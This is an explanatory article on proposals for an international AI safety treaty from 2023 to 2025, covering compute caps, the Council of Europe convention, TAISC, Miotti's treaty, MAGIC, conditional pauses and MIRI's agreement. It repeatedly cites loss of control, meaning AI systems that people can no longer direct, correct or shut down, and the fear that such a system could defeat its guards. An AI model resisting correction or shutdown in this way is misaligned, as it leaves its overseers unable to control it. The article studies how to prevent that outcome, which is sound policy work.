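# Proposals for an international AI safety treaty, 2023 to 2025

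## Training compute, treaties and the Council of Europe Convention

Under an international AI safety treaty, states would accept legal limits on the development of the most powerful AI systems. No such treaty is in force. Between 2023 and 2025 campaigners and scholars published several drafts, including the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) and the pause proposals of the campaign group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These campaigners and scholars worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Most of the drafts would limit training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

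Governments meanwhile negotiated a different AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Convention), which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It deals with harm to people's rights and to democratic institutions, and contains no limit on training compute.

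### Training compute and why drafters would limit it

A large AI model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training a computer feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, compares the network's guess about the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the next guess comes out better. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation gives the total for a training run:

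C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or 4 more operations.

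The formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times as much, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of those years, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a training run as large as Llama's would take 16,000 of them about ten weeks.

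Treaty drafters like compute largely because 16,000 chips are hard to hide. They sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. A government can count chips and also withhold them, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022. Data and algorithms, the other two ingredients of a model, are much easier to copy and smuggle.

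The other reason is that capability tends to rise with compute. Developers have found that a network's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as they use more FLOP in training. They also know before a training run begins roughly how much compute it will use. A compute rule can therefore apply in advance, whereas testers can look for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Such a rule sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers must meet some duty, such as getting a licence or undergoing an audit. If training above the threshold is banned, the threshold is a compute cap.

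Training compute is only a proxy for a model's capability. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than the 5.0 × 10²³ used for its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla did clearly better because DeepMind had made the network smaller and trained it on far more text. Such improvements continue, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. The formula also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, and developers have learned to get better answers by using more of it. A treaty that relies on FLOP needs to define which computation counts and include a way to lower the cap.

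### How a treaty comes to bind

In most cases, a state legally commits to carrying out a treaty by ratifying it, not by signing it. A government that signs endorses the text, and its only duty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification usually follows a domestic vote. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree.

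A treaty does not bind even the states that have ratified it until it enters into force, and the negotiators choose the condition for that. A demanding condition can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and more than 170 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and several of them have not ratified. With an easy condition, a treaty may take effect without the states that matter most, since it binds only those that join. Members can also usually withdraw after a notice period. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

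A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims, general duties and a standing body, and leave numerical limits to later agreements. The usual example of success is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little beyond research and co-operation, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. This method starts negotiations early, but the second agreement may never follow.

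Drafters of AI treaties have borrowed mainly from three existing arrangements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. AI drafters borrow the idea that a state gives up the dangerous version of a technology in exchange for a share in the benefits of the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a model for how treaty parties can verify that the others comply. Its inspectors compare a state's declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with what they find on site, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states set up in 1954, is the precedent for doing expensive research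 together instead of competing.

The nuclear comparison suits chips better than trained models. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy in hours, and no inspector could count the copies. This is one reason to intervene at the training stage.

These ideas were all circulating by 2023. In March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union at Bletchley Park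 for the first AI Safety Summit. The Convention's negotiators were well into their work by then. The Explanatory Report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that inspired them.

### What the Convention obliges states to do

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It began studying an AI treaty in 2019, and from 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted and negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, along with the EU and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. China did not take part. The member states' ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

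Article 1 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to the treaty, in proportion to the severity and likelihood of harm. Because parties may "maintain" measures, a state that thinks its existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. Under the Council of Europe's commentary, administrative measures and non-binding guidance also count. The drafters wanted states to apply the human rights they already recognise to the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and did not mean to create new ones.

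Most of the duties are broad. Parties must protect human rights (Article 4) and keep AI from undermining elections, courts and the separation of powers (Article 5). Articles 7 to 13 add principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and "safe innovation", which mostly means supervised environments for testing new systems.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who receives a benefit, Article 14 of the Council of Europe Convention requires the state to ensure that the system is documented, that a refused applicant can learn enough to contest the decision, and that the applicant can complain to an authority. Article 15 adds that people should, where appropriate, know that they are dealing with a machine.

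Article 16 comes closest to the treaty campaigners' concerns. Parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat this throughout a system's life, and require tests before first use "where appropriate". They must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI. According to the Council of Europe's explanation of the clause, each party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights and whether to ban them, and should review any ban so that it can be lifted later. A government that assessed the need for a ban and banned nothing would have complied. The clause covers uses of AI and does not refer to the training of a model as such.

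### Companies, national security and research

The Council of Europe Convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 gives each party a choice. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly to companies, or it can address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the Council of Europe, the second option can consist of voluntary measures. A state must do something about private AI, but the text barely specifies how much.

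Few signatories have declared whether they will apply the convention's obligations directly to companies or take other measures. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed three declarations as of 23 October 2026. Norway and the EU will apply the obligations directly, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had made no declaration and need not make one before it ratifies.

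The Convention has separate exemptions for national security and national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Council of Europe says this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so a private contractor to an intelligence agency can also fall outside the treaty. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. National defence is excluded entirely. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

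Article 3 of the Council of Europe Convention contains a less conspicuous exemption, for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". It applies unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory training its next model would therefore normally be exempt until release, while the compute treaties focus on the training stage. According to the Council of Europe, however, once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention too. The parties must also, as appropriate, share information about significant risks that arise in research, even if that research is exempt.

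The treatment of companies and the security exemptions drew most of the criticism during the negotiations. In early 2024 a large group of civil society organisations asked the negotiators to treat public and private actors alike and to drop the blanket exemptions for security and defence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, complained that the provisions were so general that states would apply them differently. According to press accounts at the time, the United States wanted a treaty for public bodies that left companies to each state's discretion, while the European Commission wanted companies included. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's scope, for both authorities and companies, to the setting in which states negotiated it.

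The critics seem to have been right about the text, since the exemptions survived and Article 3 contains the opt-out for companies. Some of the language also became milder. In the December 2023 draft, which Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces, one option for the preamble included a need to promote "technical robustness and safety". The corresponding line in the final preamble is about digital literacy, knowledge and trust. But the critics could not show that a stricter treaty would have kept the American signature, and a human rights treaty on AI without the United States would have left out most of the industry.

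### Oversight, entry into force and current status

The Convention has no inspectors. Its follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the member governments discuss problems, exchange information and make recommendations. The Council of Europe notes that these recommendations are not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. Each party reports on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. National bodies handle day-to-day supervision, and Article 26 requires them to be independent and to have adequate powers and resources. Parties negotiate any disagreements about what the treaty means.

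Amending the Council of Europe Convention would be slow, because Article 28 requires every party to accept an amendment before it takes effect. The Convention is a framework, and its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could in theory add a protocol on advanced AI. Getting the right states to join is harder. Only Council of Europe members, the non-member states that took part in the negotiations and the EU may sign. Any other country, including China, would have to wait until the Convention is in force and then receive an invitation approved by all existing parties. Leaving is easier, since a party can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, on about three months' notice.

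The Convention needs only five signatories to ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on the opening day in Vilnius, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21 when Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

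Ratifications have come much more slowly. The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026, at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe Treaty Office's monthly list, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). By early November 2026, the convention had two of the five ratifications it needs, but only one of the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

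The Convention was therefore not yet in force, although the Council of Europe's website already lists the EU under "Parties". No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, the two member states still needed must come from a group that includes Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If all three outstanding ratifications had arrived in December 2026, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

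## Treaties with a fixed limit on training compute

### The case for a number

Supporters of a compute cap start from the view that nobody can yet show an advanced AI system to be safe. Tests for dangerous abilities cover only the scenarios their designers thought of, and users have often found new abilities in a model long after its release. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argues that even when a test finds a dangerous ability, developers have no reliable way to remove it. Miotti and Wasil, who both worked for the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the paper for the Bletchley summit.

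Miotti and Wasil criticized responsible scaling policies, in which a company voluntarily promises to test its models as they grow and to add safeguards if the tests find something dangerous. Under such a policy, a company may keep training until someone demonstrates a danger. Miotti and Wasil wanted AI companies to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable, as nuclear power operators must. They pointed out that Anthropic had published a scaling policy without knowing which safeguards its future human-level systems would need. The policies also let a company drop its own limits if it thought a rival was being reckless.

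Timing is another argument for a compute limit. If a system can gain abilities quickly during training, an audit of the finished model comes too late, whereas a FLOP limit takes effect beforehand. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) observe in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that governments do not wait for someone to engineer a new biological weapon before they control it. A regulator can also apply a FLOP limit without understanding the model. The limit would affect only a handful of companies, and because it would apply to all of them, none would fall behind a rival by stopping.

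This reasoning supports having a cap better than it supports any particular number. Miotti and Wasil proposed 10²⁴ FLOP, which they describe as around the size of ChatGPT. They cite a 1998 forecast, based on the processing power of the brain, that computers would match human intellect in the 2020s. They also cite GPT-4's exam results and predictions by AI executives, such as the even odds that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave for human-level AI by 2028. None of this ties danger to 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times as much compute, and anyone has been able to download it since July 2024 without a catastrophe following. The number was too low as an estimate of where the risk of extinction begins. Its defenders can fairly answer that they wanted a safety margin because nobody can locate the danger point in advance, but the cap would also have delayed useful systems.

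### The open letter and TAISC

Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the first prominent call for a treaty of this kind. The open letter came out at the end of October 2023, just before the summit. Its signatories asked for four things:

- global compute thresholds, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve
- a "CERN for AI safety", where countries would pool money and researchers
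- access for everyone to safe models through APIs, interfaces that let people use a model without holding a copy, so that states have less reason to race
- a compliance commission to monitor the parties, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

They also asked the governments at Bletchley to set up a working group, with broad international support, to draft a blueprint for the treaty.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese researcher on AI safety who had briefed the UN Security Council. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) also lists the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board. Bengio's own statement asked for less than a cap. He wanted governments to agree that companies building systems above some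 level of compute should be able to demonstrate that those systems are safe, and a licensing scheme would satisfy that.

Bilge was also the lead author of TAISC, which set specific compute limits. This description follows a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. TAISC's rules begin at 10²³ FLOP, above which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory may train models. The laboratory would also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. No one, including the laboratory, may train a model using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

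The lower limit would have barred companies from training another model with as much compute as GPT-3, which had already exceeded it in 2020. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By that estimate, the joint laboratory could have used only slightly more compute than OpenAI had already used by March 2023.

The low starting point also makes enforcement harder. At the speed given earlier, a hundred H100 chips perform 10²³ FLOP in about a month. That many chips fit in an ordinary server room, so a compliance commission would have to look for sites far smaller than the giant data centres that make limiting compute attractive to treaty drafters.

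### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) followed in November 2023 with a full treaty text of fourteen articles. Miotti modelled the text partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and also drew on TAISC. Miotti is the only author listed on the paper, although Scholefield and colleagues credit Wasil as co-author.

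Article II contains the main obligations and sets a Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10²⁴. Between the two, anyone who develops or uses a system must follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states must prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for both civilian and military purposes. The text makes no exception for existing models, so a state that joined in 2023 would have had to ban the use of GPT-4.

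Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use. The definitions in Article I rely on "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but offer no test for it. Parties could argue for years over whether a given model qualifies, a dispute that a fixed compute limit is largely meant to avoid.

The treaty leaves unclear which computation counts toward its limit. Article I defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most large training runs at 16 bits or fewer, so a lawyer could argue that those runs do not count. It is also unclear whether computation after the main training run counts.

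The 10²¹ figure is very low, since a single H100 could reach it in about a month. Article V obliges states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but does not specify how many chips count as a large concentration. The reports must allow others to check that declared sites stay below the Moratorium Threshold and to detect undeclared sites. The parties promise only to negotiate inspections by independent evaluators.

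Article IV requires each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a training run that is about to cross the Moratorium Threshold or cutting off access to a dangerous model already in use. Article VIII adds whistleblower protections and a hotline between leaders. States must report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any response.

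The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Article VI commits them to negotiate an international agency that would verify compliance, adjust both thresholds and do research on controlling powerful systems. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Miotti's treaty would be easy to bring into force and fairly easy to leave. It would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so any two states could activate it, including two with no AI industry. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawal wording comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Six months is ample time to prepare a training run, and a rival's breakthrough in AI is the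 kind of event a government would cite.

*Taking control* set out a timetable for the treaty. One major country would impose a national cap and build a "kill switch", a tested means of halting training runs and withdrawing models. Governments would see the treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. No such treaty was ready for signature by then. The two papers offer states little to offset the commercial loss. The treaty promises a share in the benefits of safe AI, while Miotti and Wasil would also deny advanced chips to states that stay out and use sanctions where necessary.

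### Licences and trade restrictions instead of a cap

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposes a milder plan whose strength is its incentives. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify the countries that meet them, while national regulators would deal with the companies. The plan is modeled on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each state supervises its airlines.

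A certified country would license models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, and Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the data, training procedure and hardware, and the regulator could check afterwards that the run took place as described. Companies that train large models would also need a licence as firms, which they could lose. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 H100s take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations.

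The plan would be enforced through trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips to those countries. Sanctions usually suffer from free-riding, since each state would like the others to bear the cost of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues would therefore make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to enforce them would risk its own access to the market.

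Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, acknowledge that the plan could fail. If one large market left, others might follow and the trade bans would collapse. Software is also much harder to stop at a border than aircraft parts, and a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer designed a pump with an uncertified model. The plan excludes military AI on the grounds that arms control will take longer. It also sets no limit on training compute, so a developer that satisfies its regulator can go on to 10²⁵ FLOP and beyond. This is probably why governments seem more likely to accept the plan and why supporters of a cap find it inadequate.

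### One training run under the two drafts

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The approximation from the previous section gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

These are the dimensions of DeepMind's Chinchilla. A thousand H100s could do the work in about 17 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | TAISC | Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI |
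|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ | No limit | No compute-based duty |
| 10²¹ to 10²³ | No limit | Allowed with safeguards |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ (the example) | Joint laboratory only | Allowed with safeguards |
| 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Joint laboratory only | Banned |
| Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned |

Under TAISC, the company may not train the model, though the Joint AI Safety Laboratory may. Under Miotti's treaty, the company may train it if it can show its government that it has the required safeguards. Miotti's treaty regulates far smaller models than TAISC does, but allows private developers ten times as much compute.

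A fixed limit on training compute would not stay sensible for long, because algorithms keep improving. A team at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on models from 2012 to 2023, and the pace since then has probably been faster.

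If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. DeepMind published Chinchilla in March 2022. Some 20 months later, at about the time Bilge's letter appeared, a developer would have needed less than 10²³ FLOP to match it and could have stayed below TAISC's lower threshold. A model equal to Llama 3.1 405B could be trained under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP about three and a half years after the original, in early 2028. At the fast end of the range, that would have been possible in the autumn of 2026.

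The drafters knew this, so they provided for reviews. But to hold capability steady, the yearly meeting in Geneva would have to cut the Moratorium Threshold from 10²⁴ to about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP after the first year. That cut would make the 70-billion-parameter run, legal when the treaty began, illegal. The delegates would then have to make a similar cut every year, against the wishes of companies that had planned around the old figure. The treaty contains no formula for the cuts and no voting rule. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some experts on compute thresholds think even a yearly review is too slow and want one every couple of months.

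Drafters have not lowered the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own draft agreement still sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half years after Miotti's treaty. By Epoch AI's estimate, training with that much compute in May 2026 could achieve what would have taken about 13 times as much in November 2023. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

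If the cap keeps falling, counting chips will eventually no longer be enough to enforce it. After six years of such cuts, the cap would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two H100s can perform in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. A cap would therefore work only temporarily, perhaps for a few years.

### Whether one laboratory should be exempt

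Hausenloy and colleagues would use the time for research in a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above the cap. Its researchers would begin with systems at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones whose workings they understood. If they could prove the new systems safe, they would move on slowly to stronger ones; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

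Supporters of an exemption argue that if safety research requires work on powerful models and nobody may build them, researchers may never produce the evidence needed to justify lifting the ban. An exempt laboratory would have no competitors, so unlike a company, it could take its time. It would also give weaker states a reason to join the treaty, since they would share in its discoveries and have a say in a technology that a few American firms otherwise control.

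Critics of exempting an international laboratory share the cap's premise that nobody knows how to control a system above the threshold. They argue that it therefore matters little who builds one, because guards and background checks are meant to stop human thieves and may do little against the system itself. If training above the cap is safe, every government will want to do it for its own projects, and if it is dangerous, an international laboratory should not do it either. A ban with no exceptions is also easier to explain to a state that has just given up its own programme.

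The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because risk depends partly on how people work. A team that proceeds in small steps and is free to stop is safer than one racing to launch a product. Secrecy is a bigger problem than MAGIC's supporters acknowledge. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. But Soviet spies in the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. MAGIC would recruit from many countries, and its results would be worth stealing. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves warn about one line of its research, methods for getting the same abilities out of smaller opaque models. If such a method leaked, others could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable.

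Later drafts differ in how they treat a central AI laboratory. Miotti's treaty does not mention MAGIC. It gives a future agency the job of researching powerful systems but includes no exemption for it in Article II, so the parties would have to decide in later negotiations whether to add one. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) returns to a central institution, with a laboratory called GUARD. One reader likened the scheme to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. The plan begins with national measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then sets up international institutions to keep those measures stable, and finally develops the science of AI that people can control.

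Other proposals limit the exemption or omit it. TAISC's laboratory alone may train above the treaty's general limit, but only up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This cap contains the danger only as long as better training methods don't make models below it dangerous. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has no privileged laboratory. Its governing council could instead approve particular activities above 10²⁴ FLOP, such as safety evaluations or medical technology, by a two-thirds vote, and the treaty's agency would supervise them. The Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty exempts no laboratory.

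## A conditional pause or a general halt

### Pausing once a model looks dangerous

The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit, first proposed in *Time* in November 2024 a treaty that governments could sign without stopping anything immediately. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* earlier that year, under which precautions take effect once testers find a specified dangerous ability.

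The Observatory expected a conditional pause to be easier to agree on than an immediate one, mainly because signatories would give up very little at first. In its view, all the AI of 2024 was far below the danger level, and the treaty would not affect narrow systems for jobs such as climate modelling. Even sceptics could sign, because if they were right, the condition would not be met for a long time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The Observatory still wanted the treaty in place early, because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training.

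In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues set out in detail how a conditional pause would work. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings as well as their answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk of loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause.

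Scholefield and colleagues give no FLOP figure for the threshold. The institutes would set and revise it and decide which computation counts towards it. They have the technical expertise, and as public bodies they are independent of the companies they judge. Scholefield and colleagues say little about why they exempt no laboratory, but an exemption would fit badly in a treaty meant to cover both military and civilian projects.

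The institutes' weaknesses matter because so much depends on their work. An institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country, so China would have to accept an American verdict on an American model, and the United States a Chinese verdict on a Chinese one. The *Time* article lists China among the countries with an institute, but Scholefield and colleagues found no official one there, only five organisations that together did similar work. An institute also answers to its government, which may badly want the model the institute is testing.

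A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* objected that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage, as climate negotiations have shown. A conditional pause partly addresses this, since the leading countries keep their advantage until a model fails an audit. But the first model to fail will probably come from the leading country, whose companies will have spent billions on it. Rivals could keep training until their own models reached the same level.

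*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) combined conditions and bans in four tiers. States would leave low-risk AI alone and license higher-risk AI under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop extreme-risk AI until adequate safeguards existed. The tiers depend on judgements of risk instead of FLOP, so someone would have to decide a model's tier before anyone trains it.

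### Halting until someone shows that it is safe

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, would instead stop development by default. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its proposal would create an international AI safety agency and apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold also accounts for a model's parameter count and any abilities that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's, though PauseAI admits that abilities are hard to predict. Whether a model could go ahead would depend on evaluations. PauseAI's priority is getting the United States and China to join, then the EU.

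MIRI's agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is much more detailed. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires parties to monitor runs above 10²². It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train a finished model further, including any model that already exists when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them publicly. Scher and colleagues thought it was too late to stop people using those models, but still possible to stop them making large improvements. The agreement counts FLOP in 16-bit operations or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total, which avoids the loophole in Miotti's treaty.

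The 70-billion-parameter run in the previous section would be legal under these limits, but only if an American and a Chinese inspector were on site and both approved it in writing. The developer would have to show its code and training data and use only techniques from an approved list. Either government could therefore block a mid-sized training run in the other's country. The two governments would also form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body beneath it could grant exceptions for work such as medical technology, even above the ban's threshold, but either government could veto them.

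Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips and could keep running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

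Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Parties would have to stop work on much more efficient training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track their employment. A new approach that needs only a few people and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

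The agreement is meant to be worldwide because a halt by a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, though those states could still rent monitored chips remotely. If sanctions failed to stop a project aimed at superintelligence, any party could sabotage it by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by military force, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

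Scher and colleagues defend putting this in writing. They argue that states already use force against weapons programmes and that an open threat deters better. A written rule can also set limits, such as a ban on occupying territory and a duty to explain each attack publicly. Those limits are weaker for the United States and China, because the Executive Council reviews each attack by consensus and either country could block a finding against itself. A state outside the agreement has also never consented to these rules and might respond to an attack with war. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they consider superintelligence comparable to a mass nuclear exchange.

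MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the full agreement at once. In its illustrative path, the United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them before the full agreement takes effect. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never followed. MIRI suggests that a crisis or a surge of public support could supply the political will that is now missing.

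Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, costing industry and investors money, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers over researchers and computing that they could abuse. They reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. Their case depends heavily on the size of the danger. They call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The sacrifices are harder to justify for someone who thinks the risk is far smaller.

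### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues leave the burden of proof unclear. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests the developer must prove safety. But states must order a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests the institutes must prove danger. The difference determines what happens when tests are inconclusive, as they often are at present.

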